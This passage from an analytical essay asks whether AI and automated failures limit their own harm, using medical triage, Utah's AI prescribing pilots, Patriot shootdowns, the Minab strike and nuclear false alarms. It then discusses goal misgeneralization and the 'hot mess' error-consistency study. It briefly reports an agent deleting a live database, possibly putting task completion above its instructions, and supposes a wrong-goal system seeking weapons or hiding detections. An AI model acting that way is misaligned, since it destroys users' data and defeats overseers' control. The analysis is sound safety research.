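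No patient was at risk in any of these tests, and evidence from real patients is scarce. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for prospective studies of AI triage in real primary care, which found four. All four tools used fixed rules or decision trees rather than language models. The tools underestimated the urgency of between 2% and 17% of cases. No study reported a serious injury caused by the tools, but none had assessed injuries, so this is weak evidence of safety.

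Who reads the advice also matters. A doctor might catch a language model's mistake, or might stop checking after seeing the model get hundreds of cases right. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the model without doctors, so their error rates don't show which effect would be stronger. Members of the public usually have nobody to check the advice for them.

### What a late audit costs

A low error rate can produce many missed cases before anyone notices a pattern. Suppose a triage service handles 20,000 patients a month, 1% of them have an emergency, and its software misses 5% of those emergencies:

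20,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 10 missed emergencies a month

If the service waits a year to audit the software, it will have missed 120 emergencies by then. A monthly audit that found and fixed the problem would have limited the number to about 10. In the harm formula, the rate of bad actions is very low but the time to intervention is very long. Every other service running the same software would miss emergencies too, as with an error copied across a fleet of cars.

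If 60% of the patients in those 120 missed cases got prompt treatment anyway, as happened in Michigan, the other 48 would have had their treatment delayed. Some of those 48 would have recovered fully, so the number of injuries would be lower still.

Whether an audit finds the error depends on which cases it checks as well as when it takes place. The software misses an emergency in one of every 2,000 patients, so a doctor who checked 100 randomly chosen consultations would have a 95% chance of finding no missed emergencies. If the service instead traced the 200 patients a month who turned out to have emergencies, it would find that the software had told ten of them they could wait. But tracing them requires knowing what happened to patients after the consultation, and a service that only gives advice may not have that information.

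### Utah's cap on prescribing errors

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that limits the harm an AI prescriber can do. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state approved Nolla Health's AI to write initial prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The pilot lasts one year, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

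The short list limits the harm from any one prescription, much as a small bank balance limited the purchasing program's losses. The AI can't prescribe an opioid or the wrong dose of a heart drug, however badly it misjudges a patient. The early reviews limit how many mistakes it can make before a doctor sees one.

Utah had already used a similar design for a riskier task, in a pilot that lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and that reviewers then check a sample of about 10%. The AI may not renew controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still approving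 every renewal before it reached a pharmacy (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good reason during the first phase, but it doesn't address what happens once reviewers see only a sample.

Deseret News (2026) reports that Doctronic says its system agrees with physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. At that rate, it would disagree with a physician about 1,000 times in 100,000 renewals, and reviewers checking a 10% sample would see about 100 of those disagreements. The AI might be right in some of them, but where it is wrong, it will make the same mistake ten times on average before one appears in the sample, and the reviewer then has to recognise it.

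Staged review is also poor at finding rare errors. If Nolla's AI made a particular mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance that it didn't make that mistake with any of the first 500 patients. Physicians could review all of those patients' prescriptions perfectly and still move the AI to the sampling stage without finding the fault.

The short list also does not limit the harm from a wrong diagnosis. If a patient's rash is not acne, a mild cream may do no damage while the real illness goes untreated. A reviewing physician who sees only the information the AI collected could easily make the same mistake. The prescription would look correct and the physician would approve it, so someone would probably discover the error only by asking the patient, weeks later, whether the treatment had worked.

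## Weapons and attack warnings

Nobody can undo a missile strike, whereas a physician can often correct a wrong prescription weeks later. A misdirected missile usually kills the people in one aircraft or building. A false warning of nuclear attack could start a war that kills hundreds of millions, so the limit that incompetence places on harm is too high to matter in that setting.

### The Patriot shootdowns

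Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and shoots them down. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an early-1970s system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the US Army's research on Patriot crews after the system shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

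The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on 23 March. A Patriot missile destroyed it, killing both crew members. Patriot's computer had taken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the Tornado's descent fitted its criteria for one. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), those criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, rather than the threat from Iraq in particular.

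The computer's classification also depended on whether an aircraft answered a radio request to identify itself. The Tornado didn't answer because its equipment had failed, probably through a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery couldn't try a second, unencrypted signal because it didn't have the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had little information about the wider airspace. They had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

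Commanders then put the launchers on standby to give themselves a second look before firing, but left Patriot in automatic mode. No launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired by itself. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the strike killed the pilot. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot.

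An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that US Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down only two friendly aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties, but those two accounted for two of its eleven engagements. When real targets are so rare, even a system that seldom misidentifies anything will aim a large share of its shots at the wrong targets.

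After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, barred it from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile can arrive before permission comes. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction did no harm, but in a longer missile war it could have led to deaths.

The Defense Science Board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control. The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the inquiry asked for an identification check on every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in Patriot tests, particularly when operators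 faced situations they had not been trained for. Other systems have the problem too. In December 2024 a US cruiser shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the causes as partly systemic.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 182. A preliminary US military inquiry found American forces responsible. But as of July, the government had not directly accepted blame, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its full report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans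 to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Most of what is public therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters, often anonymously.

The best-supported cause is outdated data. The building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and a fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times (2026). In WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, a person familiar with the preliminary finding said Central Command used target coordinates based on outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US media reports, satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence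 database. The military had about seven years to correct the entry, so lack of time does not explain the error.

The evidence that an AI model made a mistake is weaker. Central Command used Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, and Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Officials said that some staff relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. If both accounts are right, Maven passed on a wrong record that staff assumed it had checked.

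Maven can also misread images. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. But those figures are old, and recognising a vehicle in a photograph is a different task from noticing that a database entry is out of date.

People also made decisions that led to the strike. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The targeting software also displayed alerts about the old intelligence. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes a person made the final decision, though this is his opinion and not a finding of the inquiry. An article in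 Lawfare blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, not its use of AI. The US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 is a precedent for that view, since flawed intelligence led to it long before Maven existed.

AI may still have made the old problem of outdated database entries more dangerous by allowing the military to work through more targets. If one entry in a thousand is dangerously out of date, a list of 100 targets will probably contain none, but a list of 3,000 will contain about three. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Automatic checks could well catch outdated entries, but they could also give staff another reason to assume that the entries have already been checked.

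### False warnings of nuclear attack

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both built systems to warn of a missile attack while there was still time to respond. Several false alarms followed:

| Date | What failed | How far the alert went | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Test data simulating a Soviet attack entered the live US system | Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president | Other warning systems showed no launches |
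| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile numbers into US warning messages | Bomber crews started their engines and the Pacific airborne command post took off | Sensors showed nothing, and command posts received conflicting numbers |
| 6 June 1980 | The same fault, while staff were trying to reproduce it | Bomber crews started their engines | Sensors again showed nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | A Soviet satellite system reported missiles coming from the United States | The alarm reached the duty officer | He judged it false |

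The American system sent satellite and radar data to the headquarters of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado. NORAD passed its analysis to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed the June alarms for the US Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip, which cost 46 cents, replaced some of the zeros with twos. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed more. NORAD told the command it had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft as a precaution. The screens cleared,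 then showed land-based missiles, and then a different set of false launches appeared at the Pentagon.

Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pacific command post still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because an earlier step in the procedure had already triggered its departure.

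The November 1979 alarm may have come closer to reaching the president. Former CIA director Robert Gates recounts that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide on retaliation, when he learned in a third call that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

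Official judgements of the danger differ. Hart and Goldwater insist that the June alarms did not bring the country close to nuclear war, because trained people evaluated the data at every step. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, says that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and GAO testified four years later that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These descriptions are compatible, since nobody ordered an attack but crews did prepare their bombers for take-off because of an incorrect number in the warning messages.

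The Soviet alarm is less well documented, and much of the story comes from the later recollections of the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, and his superiors. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile flames. Petrov doubted that the United States would begin a war with only a handful of missiles and reported a malfunction. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits him alone with preventing a retaliatory launch. That probably overstates his role, because he could not have launched anything himself and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But they would have been deciding when tensions were high, and a declassified US intelligence review later concluded that American actions in 1983 might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

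### What a near miss is evidence of

NORAD's record in 1979 and 1980 is good evidence that people and independent sensors can stop a false warning. Between January 1979 and June 1980, NORAD and the other command posts held 147 conferences to evaluate signals that might have meant a threat to North America. Only four led to a threat assessment conference, the next level, which brings in senior officers, and none led to the last level, which brings in the president. The warning system's designers had required two kinds of evidence, heat from a missile's engine and a radar track of the missile, so one faulty component could not easily imitate both.

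A short run of successes says little about how reliable the safeguard is, however. The table has four false alarms, and on 3 October 1979 an American radar produced a fifth when it mistook a falling piece of rocket for a missile. Suppose there had been a one-in-five chance each time that people would fail to catch the error. The chance that they would catch all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

so a safeguard that bad would still have a clean record a third of the time. The record is also biased, since a failure might have left nobody to write the history.

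The successes depended partly on lucky timing. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the American alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. On 15 March 1980, Soviet submarines launched four missiles in an exercise, and one at first appeared to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that morning, the sensors would have shown real launches along with the false alarm.

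Repeated false alarms can also lead officers to trust their computers too little, the opposite of the Patriot crews' mistake. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have recognised a real attack if erroneous data had come first.

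NORAD fixed the specific faults. It built a separate test centre for $16 million, changed the format of its test messages, and installed a display that showed its staff what they were sending to other commands. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' before alerting the bombers. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown nevertheless warned Carter to expect another false alert from some unrelated malfunction. He relied on "human safeguards" to prevent anything irreversible.

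### Who may order a launch

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Officers confirm that the order comes from the president, but nobody else has to agree to it. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the country promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress stated in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's decision.

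These are statements of national policy, and other countries cannot inspect the software to check whether a government keeps its promise. Russia had made no comparable pledge when Biden and Xi spoke. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could start a semi-automatic nuclear strike if, for example, it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the country's leaders. Only a few officers in a bunker would then have remained in the process.

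Keeping a person in charge does not ensure that the person knows what is happening. Hawley says that for roughly 20 years a rule had required "positive human control" of US air defence systems, but that nobody had clearly defined the term and it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. The crew that shot down the Tornado satisfied any ordinary version of the rule, because they decided to fire. A ban on automatic launch prevents a computer from starting a war by itself, but a president who sees incoming missiles on a screen and has six minutes to decide may still start one because of a computer's mistake.

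### A wrong number and a nuclear war

The chip that failed in June 1980 had no goals or plans. If people had believed its numbers, the president might have ordered retaliation for a nonexistent attack, and the Soviet Union would have responded with a real attack. In the harm formula, a single bad action would have brought the loss close to everything within reach. This is an extreme case of what Paul Christiano calls a high-stakes situation.

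The argument that incompetence limits its own harm is weak for attack warning systems. If a false warning leads to a missile launch, switching off the system afterwards won't stop the missiles. The error may be easy to see an hour later, but that is too late to prevent the harm.

A false attack warning is dangerous mainly when it comes from a system that has usually been right, because officers would soon ignore one that announced attacks at random every day. This is another partial failure, since the system must be competent enough for officers to believe its mistaken warning.

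Defenders of the claim can reply that governments built the warheads and chose to connect them to the warnings, by keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes and planning for the option of launching before an attack had landed. Without those choices, the chip would still have put a wrong number on a screen, but no bomber crews would have been woken. On this view, the harm comes from the deployment, and incompetence only triggers it.

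The reply is right about the cause, but it replaces the strong version of the claim, that incompetent systems do little harm, with a weaker one, that they do no more harm than people have made possible. With nuclear weapons, people have made almost unlimited harm possible. The reply does not undermine the comparative version, because a capable system with a wrong goal might look for a way to reach the weapons, which a faulty chip could never do. That difference matters less where people have already connected the system to the weapons.

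The reply is more useful as a guide to prevention, since people can also loosen the connection between a warning and the response to it. Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep the officers who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who respond to it. Critics, including those who cite the false alarms, want to lower the alert level of America's land-based missiles so that staff would have hours to discover a mistake. The objection is that a real attack might destroy the missiles in their silos before anyone could launch them.

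## Whether these are failures of capability or of goal

The chip behind the false missile warnings of June 1980 plainly suffered a capability failure, but many of the other systems are harder to classify. The classification matters because the self-limiting claim is only about capability failures. If the Uber car was pursuing a wrong goal, Elaine Herzberg's death is not evidence against the claim.

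### A test with two questions

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization can serve as a test. A failure is one of goal if the system could readily have done the intended task in the situation where it failed, and its behaviour there fits some other goal. "Readily" allows for a little tuning, such as a better prompt or retraining on a few examples, but the behaviour has to fit the other goal without any tuning. If the system could not readily have done the intended task, Shah and colleagues call the failure one of capability, even if the system seemed to act purposefully.

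The test works well on one of their examples. They showed Gopher, a large language model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. Gopher could add 6 and 2, and its behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

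Nobody can retune the systems in the accidents and run them again, so the answers below are judgements based on the record. Shah and colleagues wrote their definition for systems that learn, whereas the 737 MAX software and the Flash Crash sell program followed fixed rules. For those two, the closest equivalent of a little tuning is a small change to the code or settings.

| System | Could it readily have done the intended task? | Does its behaviour fit another goal? | Classification |
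|---|---|---|---|
| Uber car | No, although its sensors had the information | Mostly not, since its predictions kept changing | Capability failure |
| 737 MAX software (MCAS) | Not with one sensor | Yes, but a trivial one: push the nose down whenever the sensor reads high | Probably a capability failure |
| Flash Crash sell program | Yes, with settings that took account of price | Yes: sell 9% of trading volume at any price | Wrong goal, chosen by its users |
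| Epic's first sepsis model | Unclear | Partly: pick out patients whom doctors already suspect | No clear answer |
| PocketOS's database-deleting agent | Probably, if it had checked what it was deleting | Perhaps: finish the task whatever the rules say | No clear answer |

The Uber car is the clearest capability failure of the five. Its software switched between incompatible predictions of where Herzberg was going, and no goal explains that pattern. The one-second delay before braking fits the goal of a smooth ride, but Uber's engineers chose that delay, and the car had already been misjudging her for more than four seconds when it began. Uber said that its revised software would have braked in time, which is consistent with a capability failure because rewriting software after a crash usually adds an ability it lacked.

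MCAS exposes a weakness in the test. It was perfect at pushing the nose down whenever its sensor read high, but any system that follows a fixed rule is perfect at following that rule. Shah and colleagues require the other task in their own examples to be "non-trivial", but people can disagree about what is trivial and about how much change counts as a little. I would count this as a capability failure because MCAS, as Boeing built it, had no way to tell a false reading from a true one. Someone who considers a comparison with the second sensor a minor adjustment could conclude that it was a failure of goal.

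The Flash Crash probably doesn't count against the self-limiting claim. The program faithfully sold a fixed share of the volume, which was a proxy for selling without disturbing the market. It was therefore pursuing a wrong goal, though this was not goal misgeneralization, which requires correct feedback in training. The case also shows that a system needs very little skill to pursue a wrong goal.

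The sepsis model is harder to classify because it may have failed in both ways. Epic trained it on a definition of sepsis that depended on when doctors intervened, so it may have learned to anticipate doctors instead of illness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a similar case, in which a health-care screening system used patients' predicted costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients' care, the system rated them as healthier than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. Hadshar counts this as a case of designers specifying the wrong goal. Epic's model could be another, but its score of 63% in Michigan measures only how well it found sepsis, so we don't know whether it was good at anticipating doctors or bad at both tasks. Epic's second version did better, but it may have involved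 far more than a little tuning.

If the PocketOS agent had no idea that the volume held the live database, its failure was one of capability, because it lacked knowledge that the task required. If it suspected that the database was there and went ahead anyway, the failure was one of goal, because it put finishing the task above its instructions. The agent's explanation afterwards supports both readings.

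### The classifier that looked for rulers

The same difficulty arises with a classifier meant to recognise skin cancer. Hadshar describes a system that learns from its training photographs that tumours with a ruler beside them are malignant, presumably because doctors tend to measure the growths that worry them. It will miss malignant tumours that nobody measured, and we can describe those errors as the work of an incompetent cancer detector or of a skilful ruler detector.

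Hadshar concludes that outside the laboratory a wrong goal will often show up as a capability failure, and that companies are therefore unlikely to deploy systems with badly wrong goals. The sepsis case suggests that testing won't always expose a wrong goal. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model because Epic used the same definition of sepsis to calculate the scores it reported as it had used in training. Similarly, a hospital that tested the cancer classifier on more photographs with rulers would conclude that it worked.

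The distinction still matters in practice because the two failures need different fixes. More training on similar photographs would help a classifier that was merely bad at recognising tumours. The same training would only make the ruler detector better at finding rulers, so engineers would have to remove the rulers from the photographs or add photographs of malignant tumours without rulers. A patient whose cancer is missed suffers the same harm in either case.

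Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, helped draw the distinction between failures of capability and failures of goal, but she said in an interview for Hadshar's review that the two can be difficult to tell apart. She said that deciding whether some language-model errors come from a badly specified goal or a missing capability involves "a bit of a judgment call".

### Is a wrong goal a special kind of failure?

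In July 2020, someone on a forum for alignment researchers asked why "pseudo-alignment" should be any worse than other failures to generalise. A pseudo-aligned system has learned a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. The question used an example from a 2019 paper on learned systems that search for ways to reach an objective. *2-D Robustness* grew out of the same paper. In the example, an agent learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, the agent may head for the red objects. The questioner thought this was nothing new, because a simple image classifier that makes no plans could make the same mistake while also applying what it had learned perfectly well.

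One of the paper's authors agreed that this was a failure to generalise, but worried most about systems that search for ways to reach a wrong objective, then about other systems with wrong objectives, and then about failures to generalise as a whole. Another person replied that the dangerous systems are those that reliably steer the world in some direction, which ordinary failures usually don't do, but conceded that one could call this defining the failure by its impact.

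If a failure counts as pursuit of a wrong goal partly because it has a large impact, then the claim that wrong goals do more harm than missing skills is partly true by definition.

A commenter on *2-D Robustness* asked the more basic question of whether every capability failure is also a failure of goal. One reply gave the example of a robot that plans its movements by searching through possible paths. In an unfamiliar place the search is too hard, and the robot does badly by the reward its engineers wrote, even though that reward makes its goal clear. But the person who gave this example admitted that the robot's clumsy path could still be seen as the best path for some other reward.

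Armstrong and Mindermann set out the general problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe behaviour, π, as the product of a reward function R, which specifies what is worth achieving, and a planner p, which turns that reward into behaviour:

p(R) = π

Any pair of planner and reward that produces the right π is compatible with the behaviour. Suppose a warehouse robot is supposed to go to its charger but drives into a dead end and stays there. A poor planner whose reward is for reaching the charger could produce this behaviour. So could a perfect planner whose reward is for reaching the dead end:

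p_poor(charger) = π = p_perfect(dead end)

Watching the robot for longer doesn't settle the matter, because both pairs predict the same movements. Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough either, as the paper's title indicates.

In practice, people have other evidence. The commenter with the robot example pointed out that we often recognise when another person has failed through incompetence, and that researchers can experiment with prompts or a little retraining. If an engineer gives the robot a map and it drives to the charger, it was probably trying to get there all along. The tuning in Shah and colleagues' test is useful for the same reason, since it changes the system rather than relying on observation.

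Another commenter proposed a way to measure skill separately from the goal. Researchers would infer a reward from the system's behaviour in the new situation, then train a fresh system until it did equally well by that reward, and count the training steps. A fresh robot would learn to sit in a dead end almost immediately, so this behaviour would count as little skill. Following a guide around a landscape full of obstacles, as the agent in the sphere experiment did, would take much longer to learn. The method would answer the objection that any behaviour can be called the perfect pursuit of some goal, although inferring the reward also requires assumptions.

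### Relabelling the harmful cases

If almost any failure can be redescribed as pursuit of a wrong goal, a defender of the self-limiting claim can explain each accident that way. The defender could say that the Uber car was avoiding false alarms, that MCAS was lowering a sensor reading, and that the sepsis model was agreeing with doctors. No harmful capability failures would be left, and any new disaster could be explained the same way, so the claim would be unfalsifiable. It would also be useless to anyone deciding how much an incompetent system can safely control.

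Critics of the claim can do the reverse and say that the agent following the anti-expert lacked the skill of learning from its penalties. If every wrong goal counts as a missing skill, then all the harm is due to incompetence.

One safeguard is to classify a failure before looking at the harm it did. If the software in Tempe had mistracked a plastic bag on an empty road in the same way, engineers would have logged a tracking error, and nobody would have talked about goals. The error should get the same label when the object is a person. The sell program's label shouldn't depend on the harm either. The program might have done no damage on a calm day, but its instructions would still have been to ignore the price.

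People who catalogue AI incidents rarely attribute them to wrong goals. The AI Incident Database lists 261 incidents that stem from the failures and limitations of AI systems, and 253 of them are labelled "lack of capability or robustness". That leaves at most eight for everything else in the group, including systems that pursue goals of their own. This is weak evidence about causes, however, because software assigned the labels and the category covers any system that fails to perform reliably, which would probably include the ruler detector. Experts also disagree about such labels. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers read the same ten incidents, classified some of them differently, and agreed only modestly even on how severe the harm was.

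### Measuring how consistent the errors are

Hägele and colleagues tried to replace such judgements with a measurement. They treat consistent errors as the mark of a wrong goal and inconsistent errors as the mark of an accident. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same error every time, and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency.

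Suppose a partly random detector processes the same photograph of a cyclist ten times, scoring 1 when it finds her and 0 when it misses her. It finds her eight times, so its average score is 0.8. That is 0.2 short of perfect, so bias² is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The total error is 0.20, and error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8. Another detector misses her all ten times. Its average score is 0, so bias² is 1, and the variance and error-incoherence are both 0.

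With pass-or-fail scoring like this, error-incoherence is the chance that a system that has just failed would succeed if it tried the same case again, so it measures how repeatable the errors are. The detector that always misses the cyclist is the less competent of the two, yet all of its error is bias, which Hägele and colleagues associate with a wrong goal. This detector has no goal of missing cyclists, and may miss this one because its training photographs contained none. A system that recognised the cyclist every time and deliberately hid it would get the same scores.

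This limits what we could learn about the accidents from the method. MCAS would respond to the same false reading in the same way every time, so nearly all of its error would count as bias, even though its failure was probably one of capability.

### What the study found

The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, wrote code that had to pass automatic tests, and responded to questions about safety, such as how they would react to being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues consider their most robust finding to be that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned or acted for longer.

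Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain why longer attempts are less consistent. To check, the researchers compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length of reasoning. The longer attempts were still markedly less consistent with one another, but about as accurate.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, but a long one can do so for several. Attempts that use long arguments would then end in more varied answers because of the question, regardless of the model. Another result suggests that length is not the cause. When the researchers allowed the models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is struggling, in which case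 making it reason less would not make its errors more consistent.

The findings on model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but about as consistent or somewhat less so on the hardest questions, where the trend was noisy.

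In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers infer that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

RobertM, a forum user, rejects that inference in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that the smallest models showed bias because they were bad at the task, not because they were pursuing some other objective. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that he did not understand the distinction, since a lack of ability can itself make a model tend to behave in a certain way. That reply may be good enough for predicting how often a model will repeat an error. But the self-limiting claim depends on whether an error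 comes from missing ability or from a wrong goal, and RobertM's objection is right on that point.

The idea behind the study is older. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asked one group of people to rank animals, humans, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The entities judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent. RobertM objects that coherence in this sense has nothing to do with the ability to cause harm. A commenter on his post suggests that a nematode worm may well be more coherent than a person, yet people are far more dangerous to other animals.

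The criticism changed how the researchers present their work. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for a hastily written blog post about the study, and the revised post calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent". A co-author agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

### Are inconsistent errors safer?

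RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its tiny error is variance, and he asks why that should reassure anyone that the model will not pursue goals contrary to ours. Sohl-Dickstein answers that we would still be in a much better position, because any unwanted goal would be unlikely to stay the same across copies of the model or over time.

The answer is reasonable for harm that builds up over many copies or many actions. Inconsistent errors are also easier to correct. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. If the detector that finds the cyclist eight times in ten ran three times and used the majority result, it would miss her about 10% of the time instead of 20%. Repeated runs would not help the detector that always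 misses her.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over repeated runs is impractical when an action changes the world and can't be undone. If an agent deletes a database, for example, it can't repeat the task and go with the majority result. One bad run is enough to do the damage, even if the next hundred would have gone differently.

### Separating missing skill from a wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues suggest dividing bias into the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. The Flash Crash program had the second gap, because its instructions were bad. The detector that always misses cyclists has the first, and so does the agent that learned to follow its guide although its feedback was correct. The division therefore separates bad instructions from bad learning, but it still groups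 missing skills with misgeneralized goals.

To tell those two apart, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes rerunning tasks in which AI agents did something harmful, with changes. Researchers would repeat the relevant warning just before the agent decides. If it now behaves well, it had lost track of the warning. They could also give it an easy way to ask for more information. If it asks and then avoids the harm, its mistake was failing to check. A failure that persists through both changes points to wrong values. The post's author expects such failures to be rare but had not run the experiments.

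An engineer could try this on the PocketOS case by using a dummy database and telling the agent, just before it acts, that the storage volume also serves the live system. If the agent then left the volume alone, the original deletion was probably a capability failure and would count against the self-limiting claim. If it deleted the volume anyway, the case would count as a failure of goal.

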